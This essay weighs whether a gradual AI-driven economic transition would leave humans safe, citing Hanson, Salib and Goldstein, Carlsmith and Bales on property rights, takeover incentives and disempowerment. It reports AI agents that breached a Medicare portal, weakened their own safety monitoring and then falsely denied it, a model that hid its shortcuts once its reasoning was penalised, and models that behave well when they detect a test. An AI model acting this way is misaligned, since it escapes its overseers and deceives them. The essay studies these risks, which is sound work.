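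An American household uses about 30 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day and pays around $5 for it. If data centres could profitably pay $1 a kilowatt-hour, and nobody could build power stations fast enough, the same household would have to pay $30 a day. Food prices could rise too, because solar panels and robot factories can take up cropland.

People have starved this way without anyone seizing their property. Between two and three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943. The economist Amartya Sen argued that the harvest hadn't been exceptionally small. Wartime spending had raised incomes in Calcutta and driven up the price of rice, and rural labourers whose wages lagged behind couldn't afford it. Historians still argue over how short of food the province was, but prices can rise beyond poorer people's reach whenever other buyers' incomes grow much faster than theirs.

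It is unclear how soon AI could have this effect. Trammell and Patel estimate that payments for the use of natural resources make up about 5% of world income, with few signs of a rise. They think the share could stay near that level for a long time, and expect it to approach 100% only if people eventually fill the world with solar panels and robot factories. Higher prices also encourage suppliers to build more power stations, though land remains limited.

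An energy shortage would also weaken the argument from comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein point out that humans can sell their labour to an AI that is short of chips, because people don't need chips to live. An AI short of energy has no such reason to hire them, since feeding and housing workers uses energy. In that case, they write, the AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

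Someone who owned farmland or a share in a power company would gain from rising prices as long as she kept her ownership. Land and energy may therefore protect people against being priced out better than a general fund would, but they are also what a hostile AI would most want to take.

### When weak owners kept their property

Japan's samurai lived on hereditary stipends for military service. After the government introduced conscription in 1873, it no longer needed them as soldiers, and their stipends took up a large part of its budget. In 1876 the government forced the samurai to exchange their stipends for bonds, which paid most of them much less, and inflation soon reduced the bonds' value. Some samurai rebelled in 1877, and the conscript army defeated them.

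Legal rights did not protect the Cherokee from removal. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over their territory. Georgia ignored the ruling, the president didn't enforce it, and in 1838 the army forced most of the Cherokee to leave.

Other politically weak property owners have fared better. The House of Lords lost its veto over most laws in 1911. Its members kept their estates, though they paid increasingly heavy inheritance taxes. Salib and Goldstein note that American courts enforce contracts for immigrants who can't vote and for foreign companies. Few governments tax them so heavily that their rights become worthless, because that would destroy the trade that makes those rights useful to everyone.

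Weak property owners seem safest when powerful owners depend on the same rules and when taking from one group would frighten the rest. They are in much more danger when they are easy to single out, as humans would be. AI systems could keep strict property law among themselves and exclude humans from it, just as slave-owning societies had elaborate property law for free people.

The comparison with pensioners is also weaker than it looks. Young people have their own reasons to want savings to be safe, because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves, whereas no AI system expects to become an old human. But an AI system might expect newer models to overtake it, which would give it a reason to want rules that protect owners who have fallen behind.

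Suppose AI systems own everything that humans don't and could seize the rest, but the fighting and loss of trust would destroy some fraction of all wealth. The AI systems would gain only if that fraction were smaller than the human share. If humans owned half of all wealth, seizing it would benefit the AI systems unless at least half of the total were destroyed, but if humans owned 1%, a loss of just over 1% would leave the AI systems worse off. The shrinking human share that worries Christiano would therefore also give AI systems less to gain from seizing it, which supports Hanson.

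The weak point is that whoever seizes property may not bear the resulting loss. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the entire fortunes of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism and used the money to find more victims. Lenders couldn't recover what an imprisoned merchant owed them, so foreigners became reluctant to trade with the Portuguese at all. The policy did Portugal great harm but continued because the Inquisition kept the money.

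### Would rights for AI systems make peace pay?

Salib and Goldstein want to give AI systems a reason to keep the peace. Under current law, an AI with goals of its own can't own anything, and its developer can delete it at any time. They argue that such an AI would want to disempower humans before humans shut it down, and that humans, knowing this, would want to strike first. They give the two sides these payoffs, with the AI's second:

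| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

The two sides are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both attack although both would prefer peace. A contract not to attack would not help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

They propose letting AI systems make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then sell a vaccine design for some computing time, and a court could enforce a deal of that size. If each trade is worth 3 points to each side, peace becomes worth more than a successful attack after 1,667 trades. They cite some encouraging evidence from people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence, and in an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli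 and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

The model is more fragile than the 1,667 figure suggests. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (valuing later gains less than present ones) and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each trade is worth just 0.06% less than the one before, even an endless series totals no more than 5,000. The result depends on how much trade brings in each year compared with what the winner could earn on the spoils. To beat a prize of 5,000, trade has to be worth more than 250 points a year at a 5% return, and more than 1,000 at 20%. In a fast-growing economy the return on seized capital could be very high, while in Restrepo's model the value of human work stops growing.

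A side that expects an attack also still does best by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Contract rights therefore make peace possible but not certain. Salib and Goldstein hope that established law would lead both sides to expect peace. They also accept that once humans and AI systems have traded all the resources they want to, the arrangement depends on human labour still being worth something to the AI systems. The case for AI rights then depends on the same uncertain assumption as the case for human wages.

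One objection to giving AI systems property rights is that they would end up owning most things. An AI system that could keep its earnings would become the kind of independent saver that Millidge fears. He recommends instead preventing any population of AI systems from copying themselves, trading and supporting themselves without human control.

Salib and Goldstein would limit the rights given to AI systems, because they think rights to privacy, to reproduce and to improve themselves would probably make these systems more dangerous. They call their proposal a foundation for further regulation rather than a complete solution. They also expect that people could become immensely wealthy by trading with AI systems, much as poorer countries have grown by trading with richer ones. If so, people would not be poor, but AI systems would still own most of the property. Governments could cap how much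 an AI system may own, but a system that had reached its cap would gain less from further trade and so have less reason to remain peaceful.

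## Would a spread-out transition leave time to notice and correct problems?

Governments can settle levies, ownership caps and insurance rules after the transition begins. Hanson would rather people waited until real AI systems showed control problems, and then worked on those. In *AI risk again*, a 2023 restatement of his view on Overcoming Bias, he points out that nobody in 1500 could have done much to work out how to control twentieth-century weapons or organisations. He thinks people now know so little about future AI-run firms that they should mostly save their resources for later, or get better at controlling existing firms.

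Hanson made a similar case in a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, saying that resources people save now will have grown by the time they need them, though there could be exceptions. According to a summary of the interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, he also expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late and doubted that people had to coordinate on anything big in advance.

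Hanson also thinks a transition lasting about a decade gives "plenty of time" for the ordinary testing of large computer systems to catch alignment problems. That time is enough only if problems show up early, people recognise them, and someone is able and willing to act.

Most of the change would come late in the decade, though. Suppose again that growth speeds up by a constant percentage each year until the doubling time has fallen from fifteen years to three months. The economy then doubles about once in the first five years and more than eight times in the next five. It would grow by 6% during a safety study that took the whole first year, but nearly tenfold during one that took the whole tenth year. Testers would have plenty of time to deal with problems that appeared in the early years, but for later ones they would have to speed up along with the economy. They could use AI to work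 faster if they could trust it to judge other AI.

### Bottlenecks and slow adoption

Some growth economists expect a much slower transition than Hanson does. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) build a model around Jones's point that the tasks hardest to automate limit total output. A product might need ten steps of one day each. If machines cut nine of the steps to almost no time, the work takes about one day instead of ten, and faster machines barely help until someone speeds up the last step. If machines can do only five of the steps, output can at most double.

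Jones and Tonetti fit their model to American data. In the model, growth speeds up so gradually that output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and only 19% higher in 2060.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect decades of gradual change, but they put more weight on how slowly people adopt new technology. Factories took about forty years to benefit much from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes could kill people. If they are right, people would see many small failures before AI ran anything vital, which is roughly what Hanson's advice requires.

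Both arguments are mainly about how fast AI changes the economy. AI could improve much faster than the economy changes, because a company can use a new model for its own research without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt it.

AI research has slow steps too. Anthropic has reported that its staff add eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, argues from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled what individual researchers there get done. In the discussion, one reader described the strictest kind of bottleneck, in which every piece of code still needs its share of other work. If that other work used to take half of researchers' time, faster coding could at most double the amount of code. An eightfold rise suggests that the bottleneck isn't that strict. But the extra code may be worth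 less than the old code. Another commenter described testing more product ideas than before and finding good ones about as often.

### How fast is AI research moving?

The best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR studied Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

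The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also can't check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

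A one-time boost from reinforcement learning could also explain the speed-up. In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have got the same boost later. METR thinks factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025, which makes this explanation fairly plausible for at least the start of the speed-up.

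The METR study was nevertheless the main reason the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, brought its forecasts forward in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that 2027 will probably bring AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They take METR's figures to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. Their simple extrapolations mostly point to dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, but some of these rely on the same METR estimate, so their agreement is not fully independent.

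A second piece of evidence is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February, it has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

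A one-off gain might explain this too. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, and that the gains from two years of ordinary human research then came all at once. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of what models can do show no such break.

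Pretraining loss doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining.

Figures from researchers' daily work look less explosive. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks for checking on training runs, but failed at 75% of those for writing the code that runs finished models.

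*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses such data to argue against the forecasters. Naam compares the length of task that AI can finish 80% of the time in tests with the length it manages inside the companies. For the start of September, an extrapolation from METR's tests gives 26.7 hours, while his ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He attributes the difference largely to the tests being made up of tidy tasks with clear answers. He has hardly any comparable data from Anthropic, so Anthropic could be further ahead than his figures suggest.

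Google DeepMind's account of how much AI speeds up its progress changed within weeks. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). AI's contribution may have grown in between, or he may have been using a looser standard.

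AI has probably sped up research in at least one leading company, but nobody outside can tell by how much. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", but it also expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agents' work because research has many possible bottlenecks. None of this refutes Jones and Tonetti, whose forecast is about output. But even if their forecast is entirely right, people could have only a year or two to deal with AI systems far more capable than today's.

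### Seeing a problem and recognising it

Yudkowsky has long argued that there would be no "fire alarm" for advanced AI, meaning no moment when the danger became common knowledge and people could act on it without looking foolish. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* connects this to his broader expectation that AI would have no large, visible effects until the very end. Hanson has turned out to be closer to the truth about visible effects.

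By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026). In June, one of the company's agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal, though the prime minister called the direct effects minor. Hanson expected people to learn from small, early, survivable failures like these.

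*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian government didn't hear about the June breach until September. Failures can also be hard to understand once they are noticed. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation, and engineers who can't tell whether an agent is clumsy or deceptive don't know which problem to fix.

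A correction can also hide the problem it was meant to solve. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model only by its written reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. Google noticed the problem and learned from it because it had another way to count the shortcuts, and it gives this run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

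Tests may be losing value for a similar reason. A November study in METR's *Notes*, covering 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looks fake or a temptation looks like a trap. A model that had learned to please its grader could then behave well specifically when people were checking. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

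METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give some idea of how well a leading company can currently judge the danger. In its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

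A margin of safety that comes from models' limited ability shrinks with each new model, so a company needs to know when it is about to run out. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that gave little evidence about the overall risk. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is not much use if experts can't agree afterwards on whether it was crossed.

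Hanson's expectation that ordinary testing would reveal problems is therefore fairly plausible for faults that cause visible damage, but much less so for hidden aims. He lists hidden aims among the things that testing would have to miss in a local takeoff, and testing could miss them in a spread-out transition too.

### Have warnings changed what companies do?

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), explains that the Accord's commitments are voluntary. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline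 for external auditor* that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

If the companies meet these deadlines, outside auditors will arrive about six months after the Medicare breach. That is fast for governments and large firms, and it supports Hanson's view, although nobody has shown that this year's incidents led to the Accord. In the last year of his decade, though, the economy would roughly triple in six months.

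The deadlines require companies to hire auditors a month before there are any minimum standards for the auditors to apply. The value of the audits will also largely depend on what auditors may see and publish. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic and still couldn't publish most of the evidence that persuaded it. And since the commitments are voluntary, a company that fell behind its rivals could drop them on the grounds that circumstances had changed.

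The companies have also begun to discuss slowing down. Pachocki proposed that each lab adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measures, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a certain milestone. Twelve days later Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's loss curve in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that developers must avoid AI improving itself without human oversight, but he sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that labs that had to limit pretraining would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also use the time to find better ways to train models, and then move faster once the limit lifted.

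So warnings have changed what companies publish and whom they give access, and may soon change how they supervise their systems. There is much less evidence that warnings have changed how fast anyone builds more capable systems. Slowing development is also the most likely exception to Hanson's view that little needs to be coordinated in advance. A company can fix its own faulty agent after an incident, but it can't slow down alone without falling behind, and rivals need time to agree on a limit, how to measure it and how to check on each other. If they start negotiating only when the danger is obvious, reaching an agreement will take longer than any other part of the response.

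### Correcting too early and too late

Hanson has other reasons for waiting besides how little people know. He fears that regulation would stop progress rather than postpone it. He gives the example of nuclear power, writing that rules inspired by nightmare scenarios have prevented most of its potential from being realised for seventy years. He also worries about how much central control a slowdown might require. He notes that people have panicked about automation roughly every three decades since at least the 1930s, and were wrong each time.

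Too much caution can do great harm. Air pollution from coal has killed far more people than nuclear accidents have, and building more reactors would have reduced coal use. If regulation cut growth from 3% a year to 2%, the economy after fifty years would be almost two-fifths smaller than it would otherwise have been.

Regulation only partly explains why nuclear power stalled in the United States, though. American utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, partly because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. France regulated its reactors too, and by 1990 it got about three-quarters of its electricity from them. A worldwide halt to AI also seems unlikely in a distributed transition because countries that want AI will keep building it, which would make a worldwide safety rule hard to enforce as well.

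While people wait, they come to depend on the thing they may need to switch off, a problem the nuclear example leaves out. Regulators could ground the Boeing 737 MAX because airlines had other planes and people who knew how to fly them. A hospital that turned off a faulty AI system next month could go back to its old routines, but ten years after it had let its administrators go, neither it nor its suppliers would have routines to go back to. The hospital could switch to a different AI system, as Hanson would expect, unless that one had the same fault.

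As a rough calculation, suppose precautions such as audits, incident reports and trained human backups cost 0.5% of output a year for ten years, or about 5% of one year's output, and that there is a 10% chance of a serious control problem. The precautions are worth their cost if they would save at least half a year's output when the problem appears. They might not save that much if the economy could return to human work within weeks, but if it couldn't, a year-long shutdown would cost more than that. The precautions would cost much more if they also slowed growth for decades, as Hanson fears, so the calculation favours measures that preserve the ability to return to human work over measures that stop development.

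Hanson wrote in 2023 that he would rather "work harder on controls when we better see concrete serious control problems to manage". That condition now seems to be met. The incidents of 2026 included agents that broke into a government data portal and agents that weakened their own monitoring and denied it. People could reasonably argue over whether the incidents were serious, since most did little damage, but these are concrete problems in real systems, and engineers can study them now in a way that nobody could in 2019.

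## Is it a catastrophe if humans are rich but have little influence?

How much people should pay for precautions depends on how bad the future would be without them, and people who expect the same future can disagree about how bad it is. If humans became over a thousand times richer but held only 15% of the world's wealth, as in the earlier calculation, more evidence about rents or wages would not settle whether that was a catastrophe.

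### Four outcomes

"Catastrophe" could mean extinction, or absolute disempowerment, in which survivors can't meet their basic needs. It could also mean that a few humans command the AI systems and rule everyone else. Some critics also use the word for relative disempowerment, in which humans have little influence compared with AI systems but may live better than ever.

Estimates of the danger depend heavily on which outcome people have in mind. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reports Christiano's 2023 estimates. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance of a takeover that kills most humans within ten years of powerful AI. So he expected most people to survive about half of takeovers, at least at first. He also gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future in those ten years. Takeover and other routes to extinction account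 for 31 points of that, which leaves 15 points for futures that go permanently wrong without either.

Matthew Barnett, who has argued in several essays for giving AI systems legal rights, separates violent from peaceful disempowerment in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*. He wouldn't call it peaceful if AI systems stole humanity's wealth or heated the atmosphere until people died. If people kept their rights but lost most of their share of wealth, prestige and decision-making, he thinks the result could be good, partly because AI systems may have preferences that matter morally. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that owners and officials might slowly gather power, but he is more concerned about an AI-enabled coup because it would leave even fewer people in power.

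| Outcome | Hanson and Barnett | Their critics |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Bad, though Hanson thinks it very unlikely | A catastrophe |
| Absolute disempowerment | Bad, though Hanson expects property rights to prevent most of it | A catastrophe |
| Relative disempowerment with rising wealth | Normal (Hanson) or possibly good (Barnett) | A catastrophe if permanent, or a step towards absolute loss |
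| Rule by a few humans | A risk of trying to control AI too tightly (Hanson) | The main danger if AI systems obey their owners (Davidson) |

### What AI power would take from people

AI systems could gain some kinds of power without humans losing any. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes power over people from power to get things done. Power over people requires someone who is subject to it. Bales calls it domination when it is illegitimate, which excludes cases like a basketball coach whose players agree to the training. One person can gain power to get things done without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and her patients gain years of life.

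The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, energy and technology help with almost any goal. That reason alone doesn't show that humans would lose anything.

Bales describes two losses besides domination. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good lives for themselves, which is close to absolute disempowerment. Disenfranchisement means that humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation. Humanity would not be disenfranchised in this sense under a human dictator, however cruel, because a human would still be making those decisions.

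For AI systems to actively dominate people, they would have to be strong enough to overpower humans but weak enough to need human labour or fear human resistance. Bales calls this range the "Goldilocks zone" and isn't sure it exists. Force would also have to serve the AI systems better than trade. He thinks trade might often be safer for them, especially in a multipolar world where people could ally with some AI systems against others.

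Incapacitation doesn't require that balance, since AI systems could take what people need even if they needed nothing from people. It depends more on whether the systems' goals are so broad that extra resources always help. A system told to make as much money as possible, forever, might have a use for the world's farmland, while one that only has to advise on a single share purchase in the next minute has none. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will develop such broad goals, and he finds the existing arguments for the most radical losses speculative.

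His reassurance about modest goals depends on relatively few AI systems being outside human control. In a footnote, he allows that many small demands could add up, as when locusts strip a field. That possibility matters more in a distributed transition than in the takeovers he mostly discusses. A million systems using only one megawatt each would together take roughly a quarter of the electricity the world now generates.

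Bales also imagines a very comfortable form of disenfranchisement, in which humans keep most of Earth and AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. Even selfish AI systems might accept this if humans had weapons powerful enough to deter an attack. He leaves open whether this would count as disempowerment, since that depends partly on whether it would be bad, which in turn depends partly on whether the AI civilisation would be morally desirable.

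### How permanent would the loss have to be?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts a loss of influence as existential only if the loss is permanent, drastically reduces what humanity could become, and leaves no realistic way to restore what people had. A loss that meets these conditions is existential even if people are rich. People don't have to supervise every machine to avoid such a loss, so long as they can challenge important decisions and revise the rules that AI systems work under.

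By this test, humanity's share of wealth at any one moment is fairly weak evidence of whether there has been a catastrophe. A 15% share might not be catastrophic if people could still vote to tax AI systems and raise their share to 30%, while a 40% share might be catastrophic if it could only fall.

Nobody can observe that a loss of control is permanent. If people fail to regain control for fifty years, they might still regain it in the fifty-first, so anyone who claims the loss is permanent has to explain what would keep blocking them. By the time that obstacle was obvious, the test of permanence would be of little use as a warning.

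The paper also acknowledges that people must make moral judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. Its scale for human agency runs from 0 to 1 but does not specify how people share that agency, so a world in which a thousand humans controlled everything could score high or low.

### Hanson on losing control to descendants

Hanson doubts there is anything special about losing influence to AI. *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”* reproduces an early version of his argument. He argues that human capacities have grown at an accelerating rate, and that values have changed faster whenever capacities did. Since lifespans haven't shrunk, each person lives through more change than her ancestors did. She ends up sharing the world with younger people who are more powerful than she is and want different things. Hanson thinks it hardly matters whether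 those younger people are "machines or biological meat".

*AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a 2023 post, predicts that technological and economic change will become more than fifty times faster within the next century or so. If culture kept pace, twenty years would bring as much change as a thousand years do now. The post concludes that people's descendants would be "unaligned" with them even without AI.

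Hanson goes further in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) and argues that AI systems literally are our descendants. By "genes" he means whatever shapes behaviour and gets passed on, and for at least ten thousand years most of that has been culture. Developers are now giving AI systems human tendencies such as friendship, humour and respect for law, which those systems will tend to pass on to their successors. He thinks people who fear AI systems as if they were invading aliens are simply favouring their own kind. He compares them to someone who would ban people from leaving Earth because settlers in space might one day outnumber those who stayed.

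He also doubts that central powers could prevent unwanted changes in values through detailed control without a dangerous concentration of power. He calls people who want such control "value totalitarians", but concedes that their approach deserves consideration.

This argument makes Hanson's optimism harder to defend, because it gives living people reason to fear their human descendants too. He hopes displaced generations could retire on their investments, and thinks their property would be safer if the whole world changed together than if a single AI took over. But he admits that these hopes are "far from assured" if a decade brings a thousand years of cultural change. In a later interview with The Trajectory, he warned that humanity is losing its ability to adapt and that a more adaptive successor will probably replace the present order unless people change course radically.

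### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith reads Hanson's charge of partiality as depending on two factual claims. People fear AI systems more than future humans because they expect AI systems to be more likely to kill people, overthrow governments and seize property. They also expect AI systems to have values that would leave the future almost worthless. If both expectations are wrong, the extra fear is just prejudice.

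Hanson expects AI systems to be about as peaceful as humans because companies will design them for human roles and the law will punish offenders. Carlsmith objects that a system can fit into the economy without having values much like those of the people around it, and that the law may stop restraining AI systems once they hold most of the hard power. The experiments on reward-seeking give some support to his first point, since a model can do its job well for reasons its employer wouldn't like.

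A commenter on Hanson's 2012 argument said that people have often differed from their ancestors but have rarely had both the ability and the wish to exterminate them. Hanson asked in reply how sure anyone can be that human descendants would spare earlier generations if culture changed far faster than it ever has. That's a fair question, but uncertainty about future humans doesn't show that AI systems are equally safe.

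The second claim, about worthless values, came up in a debate between Hanson and Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts. Frank Lantz recounts the debate in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Grace thought that humans had kept a core of values, such as experiencing happiness, while their other values changed around it. She also thought that AI systems could value anything, whereas biology might limit how far humans drift. Hanson replied that the ancients cared little about happiness compared with people today, and that anthropology shows how varied human values can be.

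Carlsmith is willing to suppose that Hanson is right about this, and that human values would drift until the future held nothing that people today would care about, even after careful reflection. That would give anyone who wants the future to have value a reason to steer human values as well, but not a reason to relax about AI.

Hanson often points out that people today are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix their descendants' values. Carlsmith answers that almost anyone is glad of the process that produced them, and that creatures who loved suffering would be glad of theirs. He prefers to ask whether the Greeks would approve of how values changed if they could think it through. Aristotle defended slavery, but a good enough argument might have persuaded him that later generations were right to abolish it. Hanson can't easily defend moral change this way, because he denies that reasoning had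 much to do with it.

Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling what future minds will want. He argues that steering events so that a decent person comes into existence instead of a monstrous one isn't brainwashing. But he concedes that real AI training is less innocent, because it doesn't create a mind from scratch.

Carlsmith's argument about partiality is the stronger one. People can accept that their successors will differ from them and still care which successors they get. Caring about that choice is compatible with Barnett's concern for AI systems. As Bales notes, if AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered humans, it might be just for them to have most of the influence. But that wouldn't oblige anyone to create them.

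### When would a small share be enough?

People with little influence are safest when they have strong rights, the powerful wish them at least slightly well, and keeping them alive takes few resources. Because it is uncertain how long legal protection would last, goodwill and low resource needs matter a great deal.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay AI systems' industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Very slight goodwill might therefore stop AI systems from killing most people as a side effect of that expansion, but it would do much less to protect people from the other ways a takeover could kill them.

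*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that AI systems might acquire this much goodwill from human writing. It compares these systems to humans who discovered a civilisation of intelligent octopuses and could preserve it cheaply and safely. It also argues that very advanced AI systems would have no reason to treat people as farmers treat chickens, because there would be nothing to extract from people.

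A commenter doubted that an AI would spare Earth's sunlight just because the sacrifice was small. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar panels would lose very little by leaving a gap for Earth. The same fraction of $100 billion is about $45, but billionaires don't give $45 to everyone who wants it. Defenders of the post replied that people do spend money on endangered species, and that humanity as a whole would be harder to overlook than one stranger.

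The billionth is also a fraction of what AI systems could eventually collect across space. In the early decades, Earth would be nearly all they had, so leaving land and power to humans would mean giving up a much larger share. And if many AI systems shared power, the kind ones would have to do more than pay for people's food, and might have to stop the others from taking the farmland.

According to Wiblin, Duvenaud expects humans to go from essential producers to "meddlesome parasites" in a machine-led economy, which would be a poor basis for goodwill. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz accepts that humans could hand over the world without disaster, but he thinks a good handover would be very hard to achieve, especially if people lost control without meaning to.

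### Does influence matter in itself?

Suppose there were no danger of absolute loss, but AI systems took 99.9% of the resources that humans could have had. People would have a thousand times what they have today instead of a million times. If each tenfold increase improves life by the same amount, they get three improvements instead of six and miss half of the possible gain. If the value of the future rises in proportion to resources, they miss 99.9% of it.

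*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is closer to the second view. It puts the number of reachable galaxies at about four billion and argues that getting only a tiny share of them would limit how long future people could live and how far their minds could grow. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has much less reason to mind these limits.

People may also want to decide things for themselves, whatever they gain by it. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found that a large majority of experimental subjects valued the right to decide beyond any benefit it brought them. A follow-up in France and Japan, *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020), tested three motives: independence from others, power and self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a significant effect. That suggests people want to run their own lives more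 than they want a say in running the world, which somewhat supports Hanson's view.

Consistent with this finding, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People could keep that ability without controlling AI systems, and could lose it at one level while keeping it at another. For example, a woman might choose her work, friends and home even though no human decides the direction of her civilisation.

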